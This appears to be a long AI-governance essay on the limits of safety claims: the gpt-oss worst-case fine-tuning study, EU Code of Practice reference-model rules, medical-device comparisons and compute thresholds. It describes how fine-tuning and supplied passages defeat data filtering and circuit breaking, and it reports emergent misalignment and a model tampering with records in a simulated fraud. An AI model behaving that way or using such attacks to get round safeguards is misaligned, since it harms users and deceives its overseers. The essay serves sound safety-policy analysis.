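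The attack used 300 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $100 of computing, or a ten-thousandth of a $1 million budget. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They suspect that good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The data and tests they used, which are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to create.

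The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt included a passage containing it, as they could if a search tool had found the passage. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across the attacks. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. The damage may be limited when the passage is easy to find, because an attacker could read it without the model, though the model could still be a real help to a novice by explaining a difficult passage.

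Some attacks on the models' internal activity also worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. These attacks failed when the models had to judge each answer separately, so they may have exploited the question format rather than recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues treat the results of all their attacks as a lower bound on what other attackers could achieve.

The result comes from small models that answered questions and did not act as agents, so it is unclear how far it extends. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a more capable model could work out the missing facts by general reasoning. OpenAI's milder filtering of gpt-oss had no visible effect on its biology scores. Filtering may also be less useful against the harm in the company's claim. Facts about a particular virus come from a few documents, but breaking into a network takes ordinary programming skill,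 along with the persistence and tool use that gpt-oss lacked, and developers want their models to have all of these.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, which don't require knowledge of rare facts.

### When a small change has wide effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

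*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice. The share of its answers to a set of open-ended questions classified as misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran reduced the misaligned share to between 21% and 24%, but nobody could force people who download the model to apply that correction.

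In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment, though broad, varied considerably from one test question to another. In one case, they varied the learning schedule to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well with less misalignment, but found no strong examples. However, the original model's internal activity on a question gave some indication of how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. If that result holds up, a developer could use it to choose which questions to test first.

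The training data in these experiments was bad in a narrow way, so the results don't show that fine-tuning on a law firm's ordinary contracts would have the same effect. But a customer could plausibly use similar data without meaning to make the model dangerous. For example, a trading firm might fine-tune the company's model on its riskiest tips.

Modified versions of a model may not fit neatly into an order of danger. Suppose a criminal has trained version A to hack. It completes 60% of a set of break-in tasks but never does anything its user hasn't asked for. A trading firm's version B completes only 10% of the tasks but gives harmful answers in 40% of ordinary conversations. The criminal would prefer A, but everyone else would also be safer using A than B. An evaluator who built A and found it acceptable would have learned almost nothing about the harm B could do.

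An evaluator could try to build a second worst-case version, this time for unprompted harm, but it is hard to know what to train it on. To build a version that is good at hacking, she can start with hacking tasks, but few people would have guessed that training on insecure code could make a model misbehave in conversation. Until someone can predict these effects well, the margin $s$ for unprompted harm could be almost anything.

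Such surprises could also affect claims about capability, if the best way to improve a model's hacking turned out to be training it on something other than hacking. OpenAI's attempts to improve cybersecurity ability all used hacking challenges or extra attempts at them. Still, there is much less evidence that fine-tuning accidentally produces skills than that it accidentally produces bad behaviour, so a worst-case test remains reasonable support for a claim about one dangerous ability.

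### How much the company could claim

The gpt-oss study supports a claim about what a malicious user could get from the model in two areas, but not a claim that every derivative will behave well. The supported claim also needs a date, because attackers get better tools over time. In August 2025 no model in the study could complete one of the simulated network attacks unaided. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in every major operating system. An attacker who can use a model like that to produce training data or write better scaffolding might get more out of the gpt-oss weights than OpenAI did.

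If the company wants to publish its base model, it should pay for a study of its own, publish the danger level in advance, and repeat the study when fine-tuning methods improve. A bad result on a repeat would come too late to recall the weights, but it would at least tell the regulator to stop relying on the claim. For gpt-oss itself, the strongest claim that the published evidence supports is roughly this:

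> As of August 2025, an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget probably could not use further reinforcement learning and basic browser and terminal tools to raise gpt-oss-120b to the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology or cybersecurity. This assumes the attacker is no better at fine-tuning than OpenAI's researchers.

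## Extending a safety finding from one model to similar models

Suppose a company has paid for a full assessment of a base model, then trains a new one that is slightly smaller and scores a little lower on most tests. It wants to tell the regulator that the old model's findings cover the new one too. The old model would then be a *reference model*, an assessed model whose safety finding someone extends to similar models.

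Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives detailed rules for extending a safety finding from one model to similar models. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

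That chapter deals with *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They apply Appendix 2 to one risk at a time, so a new model may count as similar to its reference model for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. In this example, the company's models are capable enough for the chapter to apply.

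### Which models can serve as a reference

A developer may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The model either reached the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must also have received the developer's report on it.
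2. The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted if the developer built the model, or if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk from the model is unacceptable.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one (partly by testing the model), and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

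Models that nobody has assessed in this way can meet the first condition. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the people who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three meet the condition by date alone. According to the European Commission, the AI Office can enforce the rules on new models from August 2026, but on existing models only from August 2027. A new model could therefore get lighter treatment because it resembles an older one on which the AI Office can't yet enforce the rules.

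People had already used these older models without a known catastrophe, which gives some support for the exception, but such a short period of use is little evidence about rare failures. The exception should matter less over time for leading models, because a reference model is useful only for models that score no higher than it does. It could still help developers of small, cheap models, which may have a great many users.

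### When a new model counts as similar

The new model has to meet three further conditions:

1. After working through the possible risks, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", meaning tests that are relatively quick to run, the new model never scores higher than the reference by more than a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
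3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards or *affordances* (such as a model's tools and computing power) that it could reasonably foresee making the risk materially greater. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is greater.

The developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. Samwald and colleagues don't give a number for this margin. The developer must also explain in its Model Report, the safety report it sends to the AI Office, how both models meet their conditions.

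Anyone applying these rules should check which copy they are reading, because two web versions differ from the official PDF. One is from the Future of Life Institute. The other, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), is an unofficial version by a vice-chair of the drafting group. In both, the benchmarks must cover general capabilities as well as risk-specific ones, and the third condition doesn't mention architecture or affordances. Zacherl tells readers to treat the PDF as authoritative. A developer who relied on a web version might overlook that its new model has a web browser and the reference model doesn't, although the catch-all about "other reasonable grounds" should still cover that difference.

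The comparison is also between single versions, whereas elsewhere in the chapter "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with the fewest safeguards. If the company shows that the clinics' version of its new model is similar to the old base model, it has not shown anything about the game studio's version.

The company's original 400 versions, by contrast, count as one model in the assessment, so the company has to assess the risk from all of them together. This follows from Commission guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), under which everything a developer builds from one large training run belongs to the same model's life cycle.

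### What the developer no longer has to do

Similarity excuses a developer from less than one might expect:

| Duty | If the model counts as similar |
|---|---|
| Test the model internally and decide whether its risks are acceptable | Still applies |
| Send a Model Report to the AI Office | Still applies |
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model for a risk | Lifted for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Lifted for that risk |
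| Update the Model Report every six months (for the developer's most capable models) | Lifted if the model is similar for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report where needed | Lifted |

The developer still has to test the new model, so the main loss is outside scrutiny. Skipping that scrutiny saves money and does little harm if the two models are similar, but if they aren't, an outside evaluator is the person most likely to notice. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary, so the public may never find out that it used the rule. The AI Office will know, because the justification is in the Model Report.

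METR's example framework, written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, includes the exemptions from outside access and six-monthly updates. METR says it doesn't believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, so including these exemptions doesn't mean METR endorses them.

The Code contains another comparison that is easy to confuse with this one. A developer doesn't have to follow the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what he can get for free. The exemption may be a sensible way to spend a security budget, but it isn't evidence that either model is safe, because the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe.

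### When a reference loses its status

If researchers discover that the old base model can plan a serious cyberattack, it no longer qualifies as a safe reference for that risk. The company then has six months to find another reference for the new model or do everything it had skipped, including the external evaluation.

Six months is a long time to keep a possibly dangerous model on the market, but other duties apply sooner. The Code gives a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a Model Report, which the developer must do within a "reasonable amount of time". If the developer finds that the new model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. A developer that has argued that two models are alike will find it hard to argue that a fault in one is irrelevant to the other.

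The company also needs to choose the replacement carefully. If a new jailbreak broke the old reference model, another model from the same family may have the same weakness but not have been attacked yet. Chang and colleagues found that models made from the same base failed on almost the same prompts. The regulator should ask the company to try the new attack on both the replacement and the new model before accepting the switch.

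### Groups of models in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, the company's rules for managing severe risks, is less formal. Under the policy, Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies doing so, but a "significantly more capable" model calls for a new discussion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, according to a footnote in METR's review of the report's section on automated research.

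Opus 4.6 is the strongest model in the group, which makes it a kind of worst case. If it couldn't carry out some dangerous project, a weaker model probably couldn't either. This is a good argument about capability, as long as the other models are weaker at the dangerous task itself and not just on average.

Testing only the strongest model in a group is a poor way to establish how the weaker ones behave. In the simulated fraud described earlier, Opus 4.6 tampered with records more often than its less capable predecessor, Opus 4.5, but a less capable model is not guaranteed to behave better. Li and colleagues found large differences in the rate of bad emails between models from the same developer. So a report that covers a group of models needs some evidence about how each of them behaves, even if it tests only the strongest for dangerous skills.

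Whether a model is "significantly more capable" also depends on which earlier model Anthropic compares it with. Small improvements will eventually add up to a significant one over the model analysed in its last full report, even if each model is only slightly more capable than the one released just before it.

### Why lower scores may not mean less danger

The Code and Anthropic's policy both depend on an inference from general resemblance to danger. Let $b(m)$ be model $m$'s score on the light benchmarks, and let $d(m)$ be the share of the outside firm's break-in tasks it can complete when skilled people get the most out of it. Suppose that

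$$d(m) = f(b(m)) + u(m),$$

where $f$ never falls as the benchmark score rises, and $u(m)$ is whatever the light benchmarks fail to capture. If the new model $m$ scores no higher than the reference $r$, then $f(b(m)) \le f(b(r))$, and so

$$d(m) \le d(r) + \big(u(m) - u(r)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the hidden difference between the models, and the safety margin must exceed it. If the reference can complete 20% of the tasks and the regulator's limit is 50%, the conclusion holds unless the hidden difference reaches 30 percentage points. If the reference can complete 47%, a difference of 3 points is enough to invalidate it. A model that barely passed its own assessment is therefore a bad reference, even though the Code would let the company use it.

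The company could estimate the hidden difference from pairs of older models that went through both the light benchmarks and the full assessment. It would check how often the model with the lower benchmark score turned out to be more dangerous. If this never happened in 30 independent pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The company probably doesn't have 30 independent pairs, since many of its models share an ancestor.

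There are several reasons to expect hidden differences. A light benchmark usually tests short tasks, while a real attack may take many steps. Suppose the reference gets each step right 95% of the time and the new model 97% of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, they are only 2 points apart. But if an attack takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the reference succeeds in $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of its attempts and the new model in about 22%. A developer could easily dismiss the 2 points as a "minor increase" when the chance of a successful attack has almost tripled. (Real models can sometimes recover from mistakes, which would change these numbers.)

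The price of each attempt also matters. Suppose the reference model completes a break-in task in 40% of attempts at $10 each, and the new model in 20% of attempts at $1 each. The new model scores half as high, but an attacker with $10 can run it ten times, and if the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 89% of the time. This works only where a failed attempt carries no risk for the attacker, such as when he searches a copy of some software for weaknesses on his own computer. On a live network, repeated failures might get him caught.

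A benchmark can also be too easy. If both models score 99%, one may still be far better than the other in ways the test can't measure. Scores may also depend on how hard the testers tried. If the company gives the reference model a good scaffold and the new model a bad one, the new model will look weaker than it is.

All of this concerns what the models can do, and the second condition is almost no help in judging what they tend to do, because a model's score on a skill test doesn't limit how often it lies or ignores instructions. A developer who compared only hacking scores could completely miss emergent misalignment, such as the misalignment that fine-tuning on risky financial advice produced in a Llama model. A weaker model may be more dangerous in some jobs because it makes more mistakes, and the Code lists unreliability among the propensities that can create a systemic risk.

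The third condition is supposed to cover propensities, but it rules out only *known* differences, so a developer could meet it without ever checking whether the models differ in honesty. The Code separately requires state-of-the-art evaluations, which may cover propensities, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a developer that follows the rest of the chapter would have looked for differences to some extent. The regulator should still ask what the developer did to find differences, and judge its claim to know of none by how thorough that search was.

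### How small differences add up

Suppose the company releases ten models in a row, each scoring 2 percentage points higher than the last on a set of break-in tasks. Assume for simplicity that these scores measure danger perfectly and that the regulator's limit is 50%. The first model scores 40% and gets a full assessment. The company then compares each new model with the one before it.

| Model | Score | Above the previous model | Above the first model |
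|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | – |
| 2 | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 6 | 50% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 58% | 2 points | 18 points |

Every comparison looks harmless, but the sixth model has reached the limit and the tenth is well past it. In general, if the company allows a difference of $\delta$ at each step, all it knows about model $n$ is that

$$b_n \le b_1 + (n-1)\delta.$$

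If it compares every model with the first one instead, the bound is

$$b_n \le b_1 + \delta,$$

however many models it releases. Model 2 passes. Model 3 is 4 points above the reference, so it fails the comparison and needs a full assessment of its own. If the result is acceptable, model 3 can become a new reference, because its status now rests on its own assessment and no longer on its resemblance to model 1.

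A fixed reference isn't quite enough. If the company continues this way, model 5 passes a full assessment at 48%, and model 6 then qualifies as similar to it at 50%, which is the limit. The company therefore needs to stop using a model as a reference once its score plus the permitted difference reaches the limit. Model 5 may be safe enough to release but still score too close to the limit to serve as a reference.

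Measurement error makes the chain harder to notice. On a benchmark of 500 independent tasks, with scores around 40%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3 points. If each model scored 2 points higher than the last, the company could truthfully report at every step that it had found no significant difference. The 18-point difference between the first model and the tenth would be clear only if someone compared those two directly.

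A developer that treats "no significant difference" as "no difference" has a reason to prefer small benchmarks, because their noisier scores make real differences harder to detect. Adding a safety margin for that noise should give the developer a reason to prefer larger benchmarks. If two models get the same score on 500 tasks, the new one could still be about 5 points better at 95% confidence, so the developer should add 5 points to its estimate of the new model's score. With 5,000 tasks, it would need to add only about 1.6.

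The comparison still needs some allowance for error. If the Code required the new model to score no higher than the reference on each of ten separate benchmarks, with no margin, an equally capable model would pass only about one time in 1,000, because it would have an even chance of scoring higher on each. The company should also name its reference before it sees the scores. If it has 20 equally capable old models and picks the one that did best on the 500 tasks, that model's score will probably be about 4 points too high by luck.

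The Code allows a chain only if a model that a developer has accepted as similar can become the reference for the next one. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly forbid this, and its wording can support either answer. A reference from after July 2025 must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A developer could argue that a similar model meets this requirement because it went through every step that applied to it, and the Code itself waived the external evaluation. But when a reference loses its status, the developer has to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the same process for the similar model. If parts remain to be completed, the similar model hasn't completed the full process and shouldn't qualify as a reference.

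The second reading seems better, because Samwald and colleagues ask for the chapter to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. But the text doesn't settle which reading is correct, and the AI Office could do so with one sentence of guidance.

Even on the first reading, the developer has to decide for every model in a chain whether its risks are acceptable. For the four risks on the Code's list, it must measure them against fixed tiers of capability, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A competent internal assessment should therefore stop model 6. But the first reading would allow models 2 to 5 to reach the market without any independent evaluation. Model 1 might not have been independently evaluated either, if it was on sale before July 2025 or if the company had searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

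### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has relied on this kind of comparison for medical devices since 1976. For many devices, a manufacturer can bring a new one to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This process is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law.

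The FDA's 510(k) process has both of the features that look risky in the Code. Devices on sale before the 1976 law could serve as predicates even though the FDA had never reviewed them, much like AI models from before July 2025. A device cleared by comparison can also become the predicate for the next one, so chains of comparisons are normal. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one artificial hip back through more than 90 earlier devices over some five decades. The manufacturer had recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

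*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) studied devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have such a predicate as matched devices without a Class I recall. Of 104 recalled devices that manufacturers had used as predicates, 50 (48%) had a descendant with a Class I recall.

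This pattern doesn't prove that the later devices inherited their faults, because some kinds of device are riskier than others. A new device usually has a predicate of its own kind, so recalls would cluster in families to some extent even if every fault were new. Matching may not remove all of this effect. But a regulator can act on the pattern without knowing its cause. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, she should first look at the models that relied on it.

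The comparison with AI fails in a few places, some of which favour the Code. The 510(k) route lets a manufacturer avoid the much more demanding FDA approval process for the riskiest devices, whereas a developer who uses Appendix 2 still has to assess its new model. A manufacturer's voluntary recall doesn't by itself prevent a device from serving as a predicate, and devices already cleared by reference to it keep their clearance. Under the Code, when a reference model loses its status, the six-month period starts for every model that depends on it.

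Other differences make comparison less reliable for AI. An engineer can usually say which changes to a hip joint might affect how it wears, and test those. Nobody can yet do this well for a language model, where changing the order of the training examples can alter how often it refuses requests. Unlike an artificial hip, a language model also has many uses, and some people deliberately try to make it fail. If a hip fails, the manufacturer can stop selling it and doctors can trace the patients, but a developer that releases a model's weights because the model resembled a safe one can't get them back if the model turns out to be unsafe.

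## Claims about every model below a threshold

If no model below a certain size could be dangerous, a regulator could clear thousands of models by checking one number for each, without comparing them to a reference model. Lawmakers usually use training compute as that number, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

### What the laws provide

The EU's AI Act sets two thresholds for training compute. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers of general-purpose models above $10^{23}$ FLOP must meet transparency and copyright rules. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above the higher threshold.

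The law presumes that a model above the upper line has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, but can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria for this decision, listed on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, include the model's training data, number of users, autonomy and tools. The recital, an explanatory note to the law, calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

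California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model that took $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train would therefore cross the threshold after another $2 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

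An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), lawmakers removed them "to address opposition concerns". They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and a state department now recommends changes to the legislature instead. Someone could support these changes as a political compromise without believing that the excluded models are safe.

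So neither law implies that models below its threshold are safe. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is above the EU's upper threshold but below California's. The two thresholds are consistent if they only determine which developers have extra duties, but if each marked the point where danger begins, at least one would be wrong.

### The claim people read into the line

The stronger claim is that no model below the threshold can do serious harm. Suppose the company had trained its base model with only $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and told the regulator that she didn't need to test any of the 400 versions because all were below the EU's upper threshold.

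Let $c^*(t)$ be the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone can build a dangerous model at time $t$. The claim that every model below a line $L$ is safe holds only while

$$L \le c^*(t).$$

Nobody knows the value of $c^*(t)$. It depends on the most efficient developer in the world, so estimates based on typical developers can be too high. It also depends on the harm being considered. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for most models but $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

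The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may not be in 2027, although it can still do everything it could before. A criminal only needs a model that is good enough for his crime, so even a threshold that perfectly separated the most advanced models from the rest could leave dangerous ones below it.

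### How quickly a line goes out of date

Developers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, so they need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then

$$c^*(t) = \frac{c^*(0)}{g^t}.$$

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability falls by a factor $g$ of about 3 each year. Some later estimates of $g$ are nearer 6. A capability that needed $10^{25}$ FLOP would then need $10^{24}$ FLOP after about 2.1 years if $g$ is 3, or 1.3 years if $g$ is 6.

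Imagine that a dangerous model takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today, so that a line at $10^{25}$ has a tenfold margin.

| Years from now | Compute needed if $g = 3$ | Compute needed if $g = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

After two years, the claim would be just about true at the slower rate and clearly false at the faster one.

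Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, traces the EU's upper threshold to 2023. Three years of progress at these rates would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 27 or 216. A model trained with just under $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026 could then match one that would have needed $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ or even $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 2023.

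These figures are rough because researchers usually estimate $g$ from how well models predict text or do on general tests, and the compute needed for hacking might fall faster or slower. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, in which case small models gain less. So the estimates are better for setting an expiry date for the claim than for predicting when a small model will become dangerous. An evaluator could look for the model trained with the least compute that can do the dangerous task, set the threshold at a tenth of that compute, and let the claim lapse after a year. Somebody might still have already trained a capable model with less compute than the one she found.

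### Which way to move the line

The EU's threshold was under review in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page. Much of the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the current threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

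Critics of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, often made a similar objection, that its compute threshold would cover far more than the most advanced models as computing got cheaper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). An amendment therefore limited the bill to models that had also cost at least $100 million to train.

A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise over time, because cheaper hardware puts more models above it. But better algorithms also put more capable models below it, so the threshold would have to fall for every model below it to be safe. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. If the Commission raises it, the Commission may make good use of its staff's time, but the claim that every model below the threshold is safe becomes less likely to be true.

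### Ability that the count leaves out

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens uses about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The developer might then add a billion tokens of answers from a teacher with a trillion weights. Generating those answers takes about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and training the small model on them takes about $5 \times 10^{19}$. The EU's recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, but the total with both included is still only about a fourteenth of the EU's upper threshold. Neither definition expressly includes the compute used to train the teacher.

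In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, and reported large gains in mathematics and programming.

R1 was probably below the EU's upper threshold. DeepSeek built it on a model that uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP before R1's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on mathematics and programming. Because R1 was close to the best models at some difficult tasks, its training compute wasn't a good enough reason to think it was safe in early 2025, though these results don't show that it was dangerous.

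Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a system's capabilities and risks increasingly come from this compute and from scaffolding, as well as from the underlying model. After training, each user can decide how long the model works on a task. A claim about small models would therefore have to limit compute at the time of use, and nobody can enforce such a limit on downloaded weights.

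Even among one developer's models, a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the later and generally more capable model. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, which improved a smaller base model. The reversal may have been temporary, since Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again.

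Lawmakers may have little time to react to such changes. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. California's technology department reviews the law's definitions once a year. Between two reviews, a new ability could appear in a closed model and then in one that anyone can download, fine-tune or distil.

### Whether to keep a compute line

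Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as an initial filter. Compute can be measured before a model exists, outsiders can roughly check it, and a compute threshold spares developers who can't afford large training runs. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then decide what to require based on what they find. On this view, a model below the threshold is unexamined and can't be presumed safe.

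A threshold can be a useful filter even if some models below it are dangerous. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are above the threshold, and that 9 of the 10 dangerous models are among those 20. A regulator who examines only those 20 skips 98% of the models and could still find 90% of the dangerous ones. But the claim that all 980 models below the threshold are safe would be false, because one of them is dangerous.

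Sara Hooker is much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds will probably not reduce risk. She prefers thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. Her disagreement with Heim and Koessler is largely about how many dangerous models a threshold would miss, and neither side's argument supports the claim that every model below the threshold is safe.

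The EU's power to designate smaller models should catch some of the models that a threshold misses. It will probably work best for popular models, because the number of users is one of the criteria and a popular model is hard to overlook. A small model that a criminal has fine-tuned for hacking may have only a few users, and the Commission has to learn about it before designating it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large AI companies than particular models. A company's duties might begin once its annual spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They compare this with finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the company because its products change quickly. They estimate that five to ten US firms are building the most advanced systems. A company-based law could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the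 company's safety systems.

Company-based rules avoid some of the problems with counting FLOP. A large developer could not escape its duties by distilling its best model into a small one, and a regulator could examine models and scaffolding together. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company-based rules to replace all others, and they limit their proposal to new kinds of risk from the most advanced systems.

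But anyone who treats every company below a spending threshold as harmless is assuming that no small company can produce a dangerous model, which is another universal safety claim. Distillation and open weights make that claim doubtful too. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had a seven-figure computing budget, which is tiny next to what a leading developer spends. Company-based rules therefore seem better suited to supervising the few firms doing the most advanced work than to drawing conclusions about everyone else's models.

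### Failing an easier task

A more direct approach is to set the threshold by what a model can do. The usual inability argument is that if a model fails an easier task, it can't do the dangerous one. Lawrence Chan of METR says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers implicitly rely on low benchmark scores. If a model can't do well on a biology quiz, it is hard to see how it could help make a bioweapon.

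Write $D(m)$ for "model $m$ can do the dangerous task" and $E(m)$ for "model $m$ can do the easier task". The argument is

$$D(m) \Rightarrow E(m), \qquad \text{not } E(m), \qquad \text{therefore not } D(m).$$

The logic is valid, so any mistake has to be in the premises. The first premise is that every model able to do the dangerous task could also do the easier one. This may be false, because a model can be good at a hard task and still fail at one that people find easy. People often believe the premise because it would be true of a human expert.

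There may also be several ways to do the dangerous task. An attacker can get into a network by exploiting a software bug, guessing a password or tricking an employee. A model that can't find bugs may still write a convincing email to the employee. The outside firm therefore needs an easier task for each route, and the model has to fail all of them. If the user can find the bug himself and needs help only with later steps, the model's failure to find bugs doesn't prevent the attack.

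The second premise is that the model can't do the easier task, even after serious elicitation. For a claim about a class, both premises have to hold for every member throughout the period the claim covers. For an open class, such as every model below $10^{25}$ FLOP, the size of the training run is a weak reason to expect that future members will also fail the easier task.

The first premise is fairly secure when the easier task is very easy, such as a quiz on basic biology, but models soon pass such a quiz. Models will take longer to pass a harder task, such as correcting a long laboratory procedure, but a model might be able to give dangerous help without passing it. As models improve, testers have to move to harder tasks, which makes the first premise more doubtful each time.

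### When models began to pass

A test is *saturated* when models already score close to the maximum. Transformer gives two examples that developers used to judge biological risk. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, was released in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

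Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a model that can do the easier task may still fail at the dangerous one. Students need to be able to read a recipe to cook a good dinner from it, but many who can read it will still cook badly. When a model passes the easier task, the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, but the result isn't a counterexample to the safety claim.

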